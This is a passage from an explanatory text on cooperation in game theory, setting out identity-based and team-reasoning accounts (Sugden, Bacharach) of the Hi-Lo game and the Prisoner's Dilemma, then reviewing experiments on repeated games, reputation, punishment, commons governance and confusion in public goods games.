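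The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton added identity to people's preferences in a different way in *Economics and Identity* (2000). In their model, people place themselves in social categories with norms for how members should behave, and they feel better or worse depending on whether they follow those norms. A farmer who believes that people in her village look after the channel would feel worse if she stayed at home, even if she cared nothing for her neighbours' crops. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting always earns 1 more, so she would cooperate if acting out of character lowered her utility by more than 1. Identity can also discourage cooperation, as it might for someone whose friends pride themselves on never being taken for fools.

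Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, doubted that all concern for others works by making the helper feel better. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you choose an act even though another would leave you better off. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) describes his formal model of this, in which a person can rank the possible outcomes in several ways, some selfish and some not. She ranks these rankings by her moral principles, then chooses one to act on. Sen later connected commitment with identity. In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), he suggested that members of a community may follow its rules towards each other without asking whether each act serves their own goals. In the formal model, however, each person still acts alone on a ranking of outcomes, and Gold and Sugden's main example shows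 that this is not always enough.

### The Hi-Lo game

The Hi-Lo game has the following payoffs.

| | Other chooses Hi | Other chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **You choose Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nearly everyone chooses Hi. Gold and Sugden report an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 Dutch students did so, even when Hi paid only 10 for every 9 that Lo paid.

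Explaining why a rational player should choose Hi is surprisingly hard, because the game has two equilibria, one where both players choose Hi and one where both choose Lo. Hi is the better choice for you if the chance that the other player will choose it is more than 1/3. To estimate that chance, you have to think about what he expects you to do, which depends on what he thinks you expect of him, and so on without end. You would both prefer the outcome where you both choose Hi, but neither of you can bring it about alone.

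Caring about each other doesn't help. Because both players get the same payoff in every cell, any mix of the two payoffs equals the original payoff whatever the value of *w*, so two perfect altruists would face the same problem as two egoists. Gold and Sugden show that other common transformations don't help either. A dislike of inequality has no effect, since the players are equal in every outcome. A wish to repay kindness has no effect either, because two players who both choose Lo are each doing the most they can for the other, given the other's choice. An identity that required people to choose Hi would make a difference if it mattered enough to them, but it wouldn't explain why the group has this rule and not the opposite one.

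A player who assumes that the other is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo will choose Hi, because it is then worth 1 on average and Lo is worth 1/2. Colman and Gold point out that if this reasoning were sound, the other player would use it too and would certainly choose Hi, which contradicts the assumption. People may still reason this way, so the popularity of Hi does not prove that they reason as a team. Gold and Sugden accept that several theories of imperfect reasoning predict Hi, but they find it unsatisfactory to need such a theory for such a transparent game.

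### Reasoning as a team

If the players ask what *we* should do, the answer is easy: we should both choose Hi, so I should choose Hi. Several philosophers and economists have proposed forms of this team reasoning, and Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed two of the most detailed. Gold and Sugden set out the common core in steps much like these:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Each member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
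3. Each member wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible.
4. One combination of actions achieves it better than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

The second, third and fourth steps must be common knowledge. For a group with one member, the steps describe ordinary individual reasoning, so standard game theory is a special case of this theory.

A team reasoner concludes "choose Hi", not "choose Hi if the other player will". She still needs to know how the other player sees the situation, but she can work out his choice from that, so she escapes the endless guessing.

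The same steps lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the group's objective is the highest total payoff. Binmore called arguments for cooperating in a true one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argued that if the payoffs already include everything the players care about, a rational player cannot prefer the smaller one. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs in the table represent what each player wants when she acts as an individual, and that she may want something else when she acts as a member of the pair. "I should defect" and "we should not both defect" can both be correct because they are conclusions about different agents. Someone may feel drawn to both, but she has to settle whether she is pursuing her own objective or the group's before she can work out the best way to achieve it.

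Team reasoning therefore changes both the payoffs and who acts on them. In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, changing the payoffs is enough to produce cooperation. In the running example, a player who gives equal weight to both players' payoffs will cooperate whatever the other does. In the following Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates alone loses more.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
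| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |

The average payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1.5 if only one cooperates. Someone who counts both payoffs equally will want to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Her situation then resembles the Hi-Lo game, with a good equilibrium, a bad one and no way to choose between them. Cooperation is dominant only if *w* is above 3/5, meaning she cares more about the other player than about herself. Gold and Sugden make this point using a game with the same structure but different numbers.

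When players give equal weight to each other's payoffs, they face a coordination problem only if the total from one player cooperating is lower than the total from mutual defection. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, claim that equal weights also produce a Hi-Lo game in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But a lone cooperator in that game produces a total of 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so players with equal weights would always cooperate.

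### Sugden's version

Sugden sees team reasoning as a way for people to cooperate for mutual advantage, so he doesn't want it to leave anyone worse off. In his account, a team reasoner identifies with the group and accepts its objective. She will do her part only if she has reason to believe that the other members identify with the group, that they accept and will act on the same way of reasoning, and that everyone can see which combination of actions is best.

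Each person's willingness to reason as a team depends on everyone else's, which looks circular. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that comes into force once a certain number of countries have ratified it. A country can commit itself by ratifying early, but it doesn't have to do anything until the treaty comes into force.

People can get the assurance they need from public promises or from experience. If everyone in a village has turned out for years to clear the channel, a farmer has good reason to expect them to do so again.

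She might have this assurance and still decline to reason as a team. Sugden claims only that many people accept this way of thinking, not that everyone ought to.

### Bacharach's version

Bacharach thought that identifying with a group was more like seeing a picture in a certain way than like making a decision. A well-known drawing looks like a duck to some people and a rabbit to others. Similarly, one player may see a Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem for "us" and another as a problem for "me". Bacharach called these ways of seeing "frames".

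The payoffs can encourage either frame. A player is more likely to think of "us" if she notices that both would gain by cooperating, and less likely if she notices that her partner could double-cross her. The Hi-Lo game has no opportunity for a double-cross, so Bacharach expected it to produce the "we" frame more reliably than the Prisoner's Dilemma. This could explain why people are so divided about the Prisoner's Dilemma and why each side finds its own answer obvious.

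If some members may not identify with the group, the others have to take this into account. When a team reasoner knows exactly which members don't identify, she can work out what the rest should do given how those members will behave. Bacharach called this restricted team reasoning. More often she doesn't know, and needs what he called circumspect team reasoning.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1 shows how this works. Let *p* now stand for the probability that a player identifies with the pair, independently of the other player. Anyone who doesn't identify defects. Those who do identify know *p* and want the pair's average payoff to be as high as possible. If they all follow the rule "identifiers cooperate", there are three possibilities:

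- Both players identify, with probability *p*², and the average payoff is 3.
- Only one identifies, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the average payoff is 1.5.
- Neither identifies, with probability (1 − *p*)², and the average payoff is 2.

The expected average is therefore

3*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 − *p* + 2*p*².

If everyone defects, the average is 2. The rule "identifiers cooperate" is better only if 2*p*² is greater than *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than 1/2. A rule that assigns cooperation to only one of the two players is never best, because its average is 2 − *p*/2. Identifiers should therefore cooperate if more than half of the people they might meet are also identifiers, and otherwise defect like everyone else.

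Team reasoners do better here than individuals who merely care about each other. Suppose that *p* is 0.4 and that identifiers habitually cooperate. A player who values both payoffs equally but decides alone would keep up the habit. Given a 40 percent chance of meeting a cooperator, the pair can expect an average of 2.1 if she cooperates and 1.8 if she defects. Yet when all identifiers follow this habit, the average over all possible pairings is only 1.92, which is less than they would get if everyone defected. She misses this because she takes the other player's behaviour as given and considers only her own choice. Team reasoners compare whole rules, so they would give up the habit. With a higher *p*, team reasoners may cooperate while individuals who care about each other remain stuck in mutual defection.

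The calculation depends on identifiers knowing *p*. Bacharach supposed that when someone comes to see a game as "ours", she also gets a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This assumption is convenient, but people could easily misjudge that likelihood. Someone who feels strongly that "we are all in this together" may well overestimate how many others feel the same.

### Where the two versions disagree

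Cooperating without assurance can leave a person worse off. If *p* is 0.6 in the same game, identifiers who cooperate raise the pair's average payoff from 2 to 2.12, but an identifier can expect only 1.4 for herself, while a person who doesn't identify can expect 3.2. Identifiers do better than they would if everyone defected only if *p* is above 3/4. When *p* is between 1/2 and 3/4, Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates for the good of the pair even though she expects to end up worse off than if everyone had defected, whereas Sugden's team reasoner would refuse to cooperate.

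Bacharach's and Sugden's theories differ even more in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma. The rule "identifiers cooperate" yields an average of 1 + *p*, which is more than the 1 that players get from universal defection. If the group's goal is the average payoff, Bacharach's team reasoner will cooperate even with a partner who is almost certain to defect, because she loses 1 by cooperating and he gains 2. Sugden's team reasoner will cooperate only if she has reason to trust her partner.

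The two forms of team reasoning predict quite different effects of trust, so a finding that people cooperate only when they expect others to would count against Bacharach's form but not the other. Expectations can still matter to Bacharach's team reasoner in a game where a lone cooperator loses enough, because she uses them to judge whether cooperating will help the group.

Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about whether people choose to reason as members of a group. For Bacharach, the "we" frame either comes to mind or it doesn't, whereas Sugden thinks a person can see that a problem concerns the group and then decide whether to reason as a member. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, clarifies this by separating three steps: noticing a fact, treating it as relevant to a decision, and acting on it. In the 1980s, some shoppers never noticed that their oranges came from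 South Africa, some noticed but didn't think it mattered, and others thought it mattered and refused to buy them. Similarly, a person may know that she and her partner come from the same village without thinking this is relevant to the game, or may think it is relevant and still look after herself. Sugden thinks people get from noticing a group to acting as its members by making decisions, while Bacharach thinks they get there through psychological processes they don't control.

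The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offered a third account, in which people form a group by making a joint commitment. Gold and Sugden illustrate the difference with the question "Would you like to dance?" Gilbert would treat it as an offer that, once accepted, obligates both people. In Bacharach's account, it helps the other person see the two of them as a possible "we".

### What the group wants

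Team reasoning is a way to pursue a group's goal, but it doesn't determine what that goal is. Bacharach assumed only that a group prefers one outcome to another if it is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. This is enough to select Hi, but not to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. He and others have often used the average payoff as an example of a group's goal. The average is easy to work with if the payoffs are sums of money that everyone values equally. If they represent how strongly each person prefers something, there may be no common unit, and without one, averaging them is as meaningless as averaging a temperature in Fahrenheit with one in Celsius.

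Maximizing the average payoff can also require a large sacrifice from one player. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, change one cell of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example so that the first player gets 5 by defecting while the second cooperates and gets 0. The average for that outcome is now 2.5, compared with 2 if both cooperate. A team that wanted the highest average would therefore have the second player give up their whole payoff to benefit the first.

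Sugden's alternative is mutual advantage, which requires the group's plan to give each player more than she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation meets the requirement because it gives both players 2, but a plan in which only one player cooperates does not, even in the altered game.

But other plans may meet the requirement too. In the Hi-Lo game, neither player can guarantee more than 0, so both benefit if both choose Lo. Sugden accepts that team reasoners may follow a convention of choosing Lo if one exists. Gold and Colman observe that this version no longer singles out Hi, although doing so was one of the main reasons for introducing team reasoning. Karpus and Radzvilas avoid the problem by having the team choose the outcome with the most mutual benefit. They put each player's payoffs on a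 common scale and count only the gains that everyone shares. If one player gains 3 units and the other gains 2, the mutual benefit is 2. On this measure, Hi is again the team's best choice, and mutual cooperation is still the best choice in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma.

The choice of goal also determines how much self-sacrifice the theory can explain. Bacharach believed that group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause. In Macy's view, interest theorists have trouble explaining this kind of sacrifice. Mutual advantage could explain why two soldiers stay at their mortars when both would be worse off if both fled, but not why one would accept certain death to save the other.

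### Whether it is rational to identify

If you identify with a group, it makes sense to do your part in achieving what the group wants. It is much harder to show that a rational person should identify with a group in the first place.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that reason could guide this choice. She pointed out that people can recognise that a group they belong to could bring about results they prefer to anything they could achieve as individuals. Perhaps they should therefore choose to act as part of the group, because this serves their own goals better.

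This works in the Hi-Lo game, where nobody can gain by leaving the team. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the best outcome for a player is that the other player reasons as a team member while she doesn't. Her own goals therefore still favour defection. She could appeal to the group's goals instead, but these give her a reason only if she already identifies with the group. Bardsley also objected that the question "should I ask what I am to do, or what we are to do?" already has "I" as its subject, so she must have begun to reason as an individual in order to ask it.

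Gauthier faced the same problem. After giving up his argument for constrained maximization, he proposed in 2013 that rational people who interact should look for an outcome that is efficient and divides the gains fairly, and then each do their part. Karpus and Gold consider this very close to team reasoning for mutual advantage. But Gauthier admitted he had not shown why rationality requires people to act this way.

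Gold and Colman think such an argument probably cannot succeed, because instrumental rationality starts from a given agent and goal, so it can't be used to choose between agents. They have an interesting reply to anyone who thinks the individual is the only natural starting point. Strictly speaking, the person who makes a choice is a person at a particular moment, and what she wants at that moment may conflict with what is good for her over her whole life. Most people think she should consider her life as a whole, but instrumental rationality doesn't establish that either.

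The same point applies to enlightened self-interest, which assumes that a farmer will give up her Saturday now so that her future self can have her roof mended next year. If acting for her future self needs no further argument, it is less obvious that acting for her village needs one. The two cases are not quite the same, though, because she will one day become her future self but will never become her neighbour.

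Gold and Colman suggest that morality is a more promising basis. A utilitarian, for example, wants the best result for everyone, and can ask which team she should join to bring it about. The philosopher Donald Regan developed a theory of this kind, in which each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences, given what everyone else will do. But this gives her a reason to identify with the group only if she has a reason to be moral, and philosophers have been trying to explain why we should be moral since Plato. The kind of identification it justifies also differs from the kind we usually see, because if everyone's welfare counts equally, she has no basic reason to care more about her own village than about the next one.

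People may still identify with groups, and Bacharach's theory could describe their behaviour well, even if nothing makes it rational to think as a group member rather than as an individual. But if there is no such reason, that would weaken the claim that team reasoning makes cooperation rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would do so only for people who already identify with the pair.

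### Whether the theory can explain any choice

A theory that lets us choose the group's goal after seeing what people did could explain anything. If someone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, we could say that she wanted the highest average payoff and thought *p* was above 1/2. If she defects, we could say that she wanted the same thing but thought *p* was lower, or that her group cares most about protecting its members from exploitation. Either way, she would still count as a team reasoner.

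Gold concedes that almost any reasoning can be represented as maximizing something. This makes it easy to describe a choice in terms of a group goal, but such a description is no evidence that the person had that goal. Payoff transformation has the same weakness if we infer *w* from the choice we want to explain. So does enlightened self-interest if we can always imagine some future benefit the person might have expected.

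The remedy is to specify the team's goal in advance. Even then, as Karpus and Gold explain, any test of team reasoning also tests whether people would reason as a team in that situation and whether the experimenter has correctly guessed what the team wants. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong. Many experimenters therefore prefer games in which the best outcome for the group is hard to dispute. Coordination games like Hi-Lo meet this requirement, but they involve no conflict between the individual and the group. Someone who reasons as a team member in such a game may go back to reasoning as an individual when she could gain by defecting.

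## Experiments on repetition, reputation and punishment

If people cooperate because they expect something in return, changing what they can expect should change how much they cooperate. Experimenters can test this by keeping each round's payoffs fixed and varying only the chance that the players will meet again, or who will learn what they did.

### When nobody knows which round is last

Experimenters give a game an uncertain end by having a computer decide at random after each round whether there will be another. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers in which people played Prisoner's Dilemmas either once or with this kind of ending. The data covered 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. About two thirds of the choices came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but their main results also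 hold in the rest.

The earliest experiment of this type gave the theory little support. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9, and cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 percent. But their participants played just one repeated game under each condition, against a programmed opponent. In later experiments, people played many repeated games and changed partners between them. Dal Bó and Fréchette used data from these later experiments to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with the payoffs of the 1978 experiment.

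| | Continuation probability 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First repeated game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation between selfish players if the continuation probability is at least 1/3. Beginners take little notice of this probability, but with experience people learn to cooperate when they will probably meet again and to defect when they probably won't. If cooperation were only a beginner's mistake, it should fall with experience in both cases.

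Across all the payoffs in the data, 49 percent of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent when it could not. Experimenters tried three sets of payoffs with a continuation probability of 0.875, which was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium in every case. At the start of the seventh game, 86 percent of people cooperated under one set of payoffs, but only 30 and 35 percent did under the other two.

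The threshold doesn't account for the loss from cooperating with a partner who never will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of *w*, grim trigger is a better choice than defecting throughout if the chance that your partner also plays it is more than (1 − *w*)/*w*. That chance must exceed one in nine when *w* is 0.9 and one in three when *w* is 0.75. When *w* is only just above 1/2, you have to be almost certain.

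Dal Bó and Fréchette found that most people cooperate only when a fairly small chance is enough. In an experiment with payoffs equivalent to these and a continuation probability of 0.9, about 70 percent of the 102 participants cooperated at the start of their seventh game.

People in repeated games cooperate less when a lone cooperator has more to lose, but Gächter and colleagues found no clear effect of that risk in one-shot games. This is some evidence against the idea that people simply carry over habits from repeated games.

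Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to begin a game by cooperating if their last partner had done so, even though they would probably not meet that partner again. This makes sense for a selfish player who is estimating how many cooperators there are, though it could also be goodwill passed on to the next person.

In 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which researchers had estimates, most participants followed one of three simple strategies: defecting in every round, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation was very rare, at 3 percent or less in all but two sets. Researchers usually have to infer strategies from choices, and when two people cooperate throughout, their choices don't show how either would have responded to a defection. But Dal Bó and Fréchette also had participants in one experiment write out complete plans, and the same three strategies were common.

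Few people cooperate unconditionally. This counts against Bacharach's version of team reasoning more than Sugden's, in which a player needs some assurance about the other player before cooperating. The popularity of tit-for-tat also shows that people are not working out exactly what the selfish theory prescribes, because a selfish player would often do better to forgive a defection than to retaliate.

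### Whether people are really thinking of later rounds

A person who simply enjoys returning kindness would also have more chances to do so in a longer game. To test whether people are thinking ahead, researchers need to separate the wish to repay a partner from the hope of future cooperation.

Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one action if the current round was the last and another if it was not. People cooperated more when the game might continue. Some also made their choice depend on what the other player did, and few of these players cooperated in a last round even if their partner had. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from this and similar work that the main motive for cooperation in these games is strategic.

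Anna Dreber and colleagues compared how people behaved in repeated games with how much they gave in a dictator game, where one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Generous people were more likely to cooperate only in repeated games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Unselfish motives may therefore matter most when cooperating doesn't benefit the person who does it. They may be hard to detect when it does, because selfish people also cooperate.

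Most of Dreber's participants said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Tocqueville would caution against giving such statements much weight, but here people's behaviour matched what they said. However, the partners were strangers at computers, and the experimenters gave them no reason to think of themselves as a group. We therefore can't infer from their strong selfish motive how a farmer thinks about her village.

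### When everyone knows which round is last

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with a random ending and games with a fixed number of rounds that were equally long on average. People cooperated more when the ending was random, so they were responding to more than the length of the game. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players in both kinds of game to predict each other's actions. The predictions were generally accurate, and they changed differently over the course of play in the two kinds of game.

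If everyone is selfish and expects everyone else to reason correctly, a known last round should prevent cooperation from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with 212. In the new experiment, people played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 per round and mutual defection 39. A lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

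The second column of the table below shows how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger for that strategy to do at least as well as always defecting.

| | Chance needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
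| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Experienced players almost never cooperated in the last round, even in the game where nearly nine in ten had cooperated in the first round. The payoffs and the partner were the same as before, and the only change was that players had nothing left to gain from the partner's goodwill.

The games in the middle two rows test a common explanation for why people cooperate more in longer games, which is that they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs to make the chance needed the same in both games. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although one game was twice as long. Players seem to weigh what they could gain from a cooperative partner against what they could lose to an uncooperative one.

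Players moved in the direction backward induction predicts, but very slowly. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down, excluding the first, came about one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues simulated further learning, more than 80 percent of players still cooperated in the first round of this game after 1,000 games. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

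Some people keep cooperating for longer than we would expect if they were selfish. Embrey and colleagues describe an online experiment by Andrew Mao and others in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players defected earlier as the days went by, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because they had plenty of time to learn that defecting near the end paid better.

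People like this could give selfish players a reason to cooperate too, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues. That model relies on doubt about the other player, so cooperation should be harder to sustain when players know more about how their partners have behaved. Caleb Cox and colleagues tested this by showing some players how their partners had behaved in an earlier game. Cooperation went up, so the model may not be the whole explanation.

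### Playing two games at once

Outside the laboratory, people usually have several dealings at once. A farmer may share an irrigation channel and a tractor with the same neighbour, or the channel with one neighbour and the tractor with another. If she shares both with the same neighbour, she can refuse to lend the tractor when the neighbour neglects the channel.

Playing two repeated games with the same partner can make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that cooperating costs a player $1 in each game and gives the other player $4 in the first game and $2 in the second. If the partners are different, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in a game when the continuation probability is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/4 in the first game and 1/2 in the second. If the partner is the same, a defection in either game can end cooperation in both, and the threshold for sustaining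 both is the total cost divided by the total benefit, or 1/3. With a continuation probability of 0.4, a selfish pair could cooperate in both games, while people with different partners could cooperate only in the first. Linking identical games doesn't help, because a player can defect in both at once and gain twice as much.

In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) had some participants play one repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and others play two at once, one with a high benefit from cooperation and one with a low benefit. Those with two games played either both with the same partner or each with a different partner. Average cooperation was the same with one partner as with two. Laferrière and colleagues found the same in a similar experiment.

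Perhaps people don't notice that they could use one game to protect cooperation in the other. Linking games also has a disadvantage if people confuse them. Rossetti and colleagues discuss a model in which a player who means to defect against one neighbour sometimes defects against another by mistake, which undermines cooperation. Treating the games separately doesn't mean that people ignore the future, since they can still respond sensibly to each one.

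### When other people find out

In Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski's *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans* (2000), students took turns deciding whether to give money to another member of their group. Each gift was worth more to the receiver than it cost the giver. The experimenters arranged the pairs so that receivers could never repay their giver, but givers could see whether the receiver had given to others. Students gave more often to people who had been generous.

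This shows that a good reputation can be profitable, as indirect reciprocity requires. It is less clear why givers cared about the receiver's record, since a selfish giver should care about her own. She saves as much money by refusing a miser as by refusing a generous person, and her record suffers equally if others see only that she refused. So the people who make generosity profitable by rewarding it may not be trying only to profit themselves.

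Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated these motives in a 2009 experiment in which only half of the participants could build a reputation at any one time. People helped substantially more when others would see their record. But even those whose choices would stay hidden tended to favour receivers who had helped others, so reputation explains much of the helping in this experiment but not all of it.

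The best evidence from everyday life comes from Yoeli, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*. They worked with an electricity company that wanted customers to join a programme for preventing blackouts. This is a public goods problem, because everyone benefits from a reliable supply whether or not they take part. The 2,413 subjects could sign up on sheets posted in shared areas of their housing complexes. Some sheets asked for names, so that neighbours could see who had joined, while others used code numbers.

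Making sign-ups visible tripled participation, an effect more than four times that of the $25 payment the company had previously offered. The effect was also larger among owners than among renters, who tend to move sooner and so have less reason to worry about what their neighbours think.

A resident might also sign up publicly because seeing her neighbours' names reminds her that they belong to the same group, in which case visibility would work partly through group identity. But people moved by group identity alone should not need an audience. The residents who joined under a code number had no reputation to gain, so they may have cared about the public benefit, or they may have signed up out of habit or on a whim.

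### Paying to punish strangers

A group can also deter free riding by punishing it. In the four-player public goods game, a player who keeps all 20 tokens earns 12 more than if he had contributed them. Suppose players can see each other's contributions and then spend tokens to reduce each other's earnings. If each token spent takes three from the target, the other members can cancel the free rider's gain by spending four tokens in total. If he expects them to do this, he has a selfish reason to contribute.

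Group members who spend tokens to punish a free rider are responding to something he has already done. A selfish member who will never meet him again would keep her tokens, and a selfish free rider would know that, so the possibility of punishment should make no difference. Even in a lasting group, each member would prefer someone else to pay for the punishment.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). Students played in groups of four, and the experimenters changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Most students paid to punish at least once. They mainly punished people who had contributed less than average, and contributions rose considerably when punishment was possible.

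The rise in contributions fits enlightened self-interest very well, because punishment had made free riding expensive. The punishment itself is hard to explain this way, since any improvement in the target's behaviour would benefit only the strangers he met next. Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the likely cause, because participants reported that they would feel angry at a free rider.

Defenders of self-interest can again appeal to habit. In ordinary life, people known to retaliate are less likely to be cheated, so a tendency to get angry could benefit them overall even though acting on it loses them money in the laboratory. This might explain where the anger comes from, but a person who punishes out of anger is still not doing so for future gain.

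Punishers may also earn a good reputation with onlookers. Fehr and Gächter's design gave them little opportunity for this, and a later field experiment suggests that they may not be rewarded outside the laboratory either. *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) examined whether people confront a stranger who breaks a norm or punish the stranger indirectly by refusing to help later. People did both, but other strangers did not reward them for confronting the offender. They were also less likely to confront the offender when they could withhold help instead, which suggests that they prefer the easier kind of punishment.

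People may also punish for reasons other than helping the group. If a contributor spends one token to take three from a free rider, she narrows the gap between them by two, so someone who hates being worse off than others might punish without caring about anyone else. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues found in 2008 that participants in some cities also punished people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves, which is hard to see as loyalty to the group. Fehr and Gächter's result is evidence against pure self-interest, but it does not particularly support group identity, because the groups lasted for one round and the experimenters did not vary how much members identified with them.

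### Monitoring and sanctions in real communities

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, mountain pastures in Switzerland and village forests in Japan that their users had managed successfully for generations. She compared them with cases in which users had failed to organise themselves. The features that the successful cases shared included monitoring by the users or by people accountable to them, and graduated sanctions, which start small and become more severe for serious or repeated offences.

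Monitoring raises the same problem as punishment, because everyone benefits from it and nobody wants to do it. Ostrom found that good rules could make monitoring almost effortless. In some Spanish systems, farmers took water from the canal in turn. A farmer nearing the end of his turn would have liked to take a little more, but the next farmer was waiting by the canal for his turn. By looking after their own crops, the two farmers also kept each other from cheating.

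Sanctions were often light. A farmer in a drought could gain far more from stealing water than he would lose to the first fine, yet few stole. Ostrom argued that most users were willing to follow the rules as long as most others did. A small fine reminded an offender of this and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught. Losing a good name in a village can also hurt a farmer much more than the fine, so a selfish farmer might have followed the rules to protect his reputation.

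Case studies like these show that people can solve a social dilemma for centuries without outside enforcement, which no laboratory experiment could show. But they don't isolate the motive for cooperating. The farmers expected to deal with each other for the rest of their lives, knew each other's reputations and belonged to the same village, and any of these could have kept them honest.

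## Experiments on whether contributors understand the game

Both explanations assume that contributors know they are giving something up. If many contributors misread the rules and think they will earn more by giving, we can learn much less about cooperation from public goods games than it seems.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, a researcher at the University of Lausanne, has argued in papers with various co-authors that most contributors are in this position until they learn from their earnings to give less. He calls this the "confused learners" hypothesis. The main rival hypothesis is that most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and cut back if they don't. Both hypotheses predict that contributions will start near half and then fall, so we can't tell from an ordinary experiment which is right.

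A conditional cooperator could be a team reasoner of Sugden's kind, who needs some assurance that the others will do their part, or someone in the habit of returning favours, but a confused learner is neither of these.

### Computers as partners

Researchers often identify conditional cooperators with the "strategy method". Each participant fills in a table, stating how much she would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. About 60 percent of people enter larger amounts as the others' average rises. Because participants play only once and can't gain from anyone's goodwill later, many researchers have concluded that people will pay for a fair result.

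Experimenters can check whether contributors understand the game by replacing the other players with computers. They tell the participant that each computer will contribute a random amount and that only her own earnings are at stake. In the four-player game used here, a contributed token still costs her 0.6, but nobody else gains anything. A selfish person, an altruist and a loyal member of a group should all give nothing if they understand this.

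Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people playing with computers divided into the same types as people playing with each other. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of those playing with computers were conditional cooperators, even though they had answered control questions about the rules. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

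That experiment had only 72 participants, and the researchers had to compare them with people in other studies. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D’Amico and Guérin (2022) therefore had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution out of 20** | 6.8 | 6.0 |
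| **Conditional cooperators** | 76% | 69% |
| **Gave nothing in any case** | 10% | 17% |

A fair-minded person who understood the game would match other people's contributions and give computers nothing. Only 7 percent of participants did this, while 65 percent were conditional cooperators with both people and computers. Some participants were given a table already filled in with zeros and could have kept all their money by leaving it alone, but 70 percent of them changed it to give the computers something.

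But someone who gives to a computer may still understand the payoffs. If people bring habits of cooperation into the laboratory, they may apply them to any partner. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors accept that this is possible, but reply that a habit misapplied to computers could also be misapplied to anonymous strangers, in which case giving to strangers wouldn't show what people want either. This is a fair reply, but it is a different claim from the claim that people misunderstand the payoffs.

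### The restart effect

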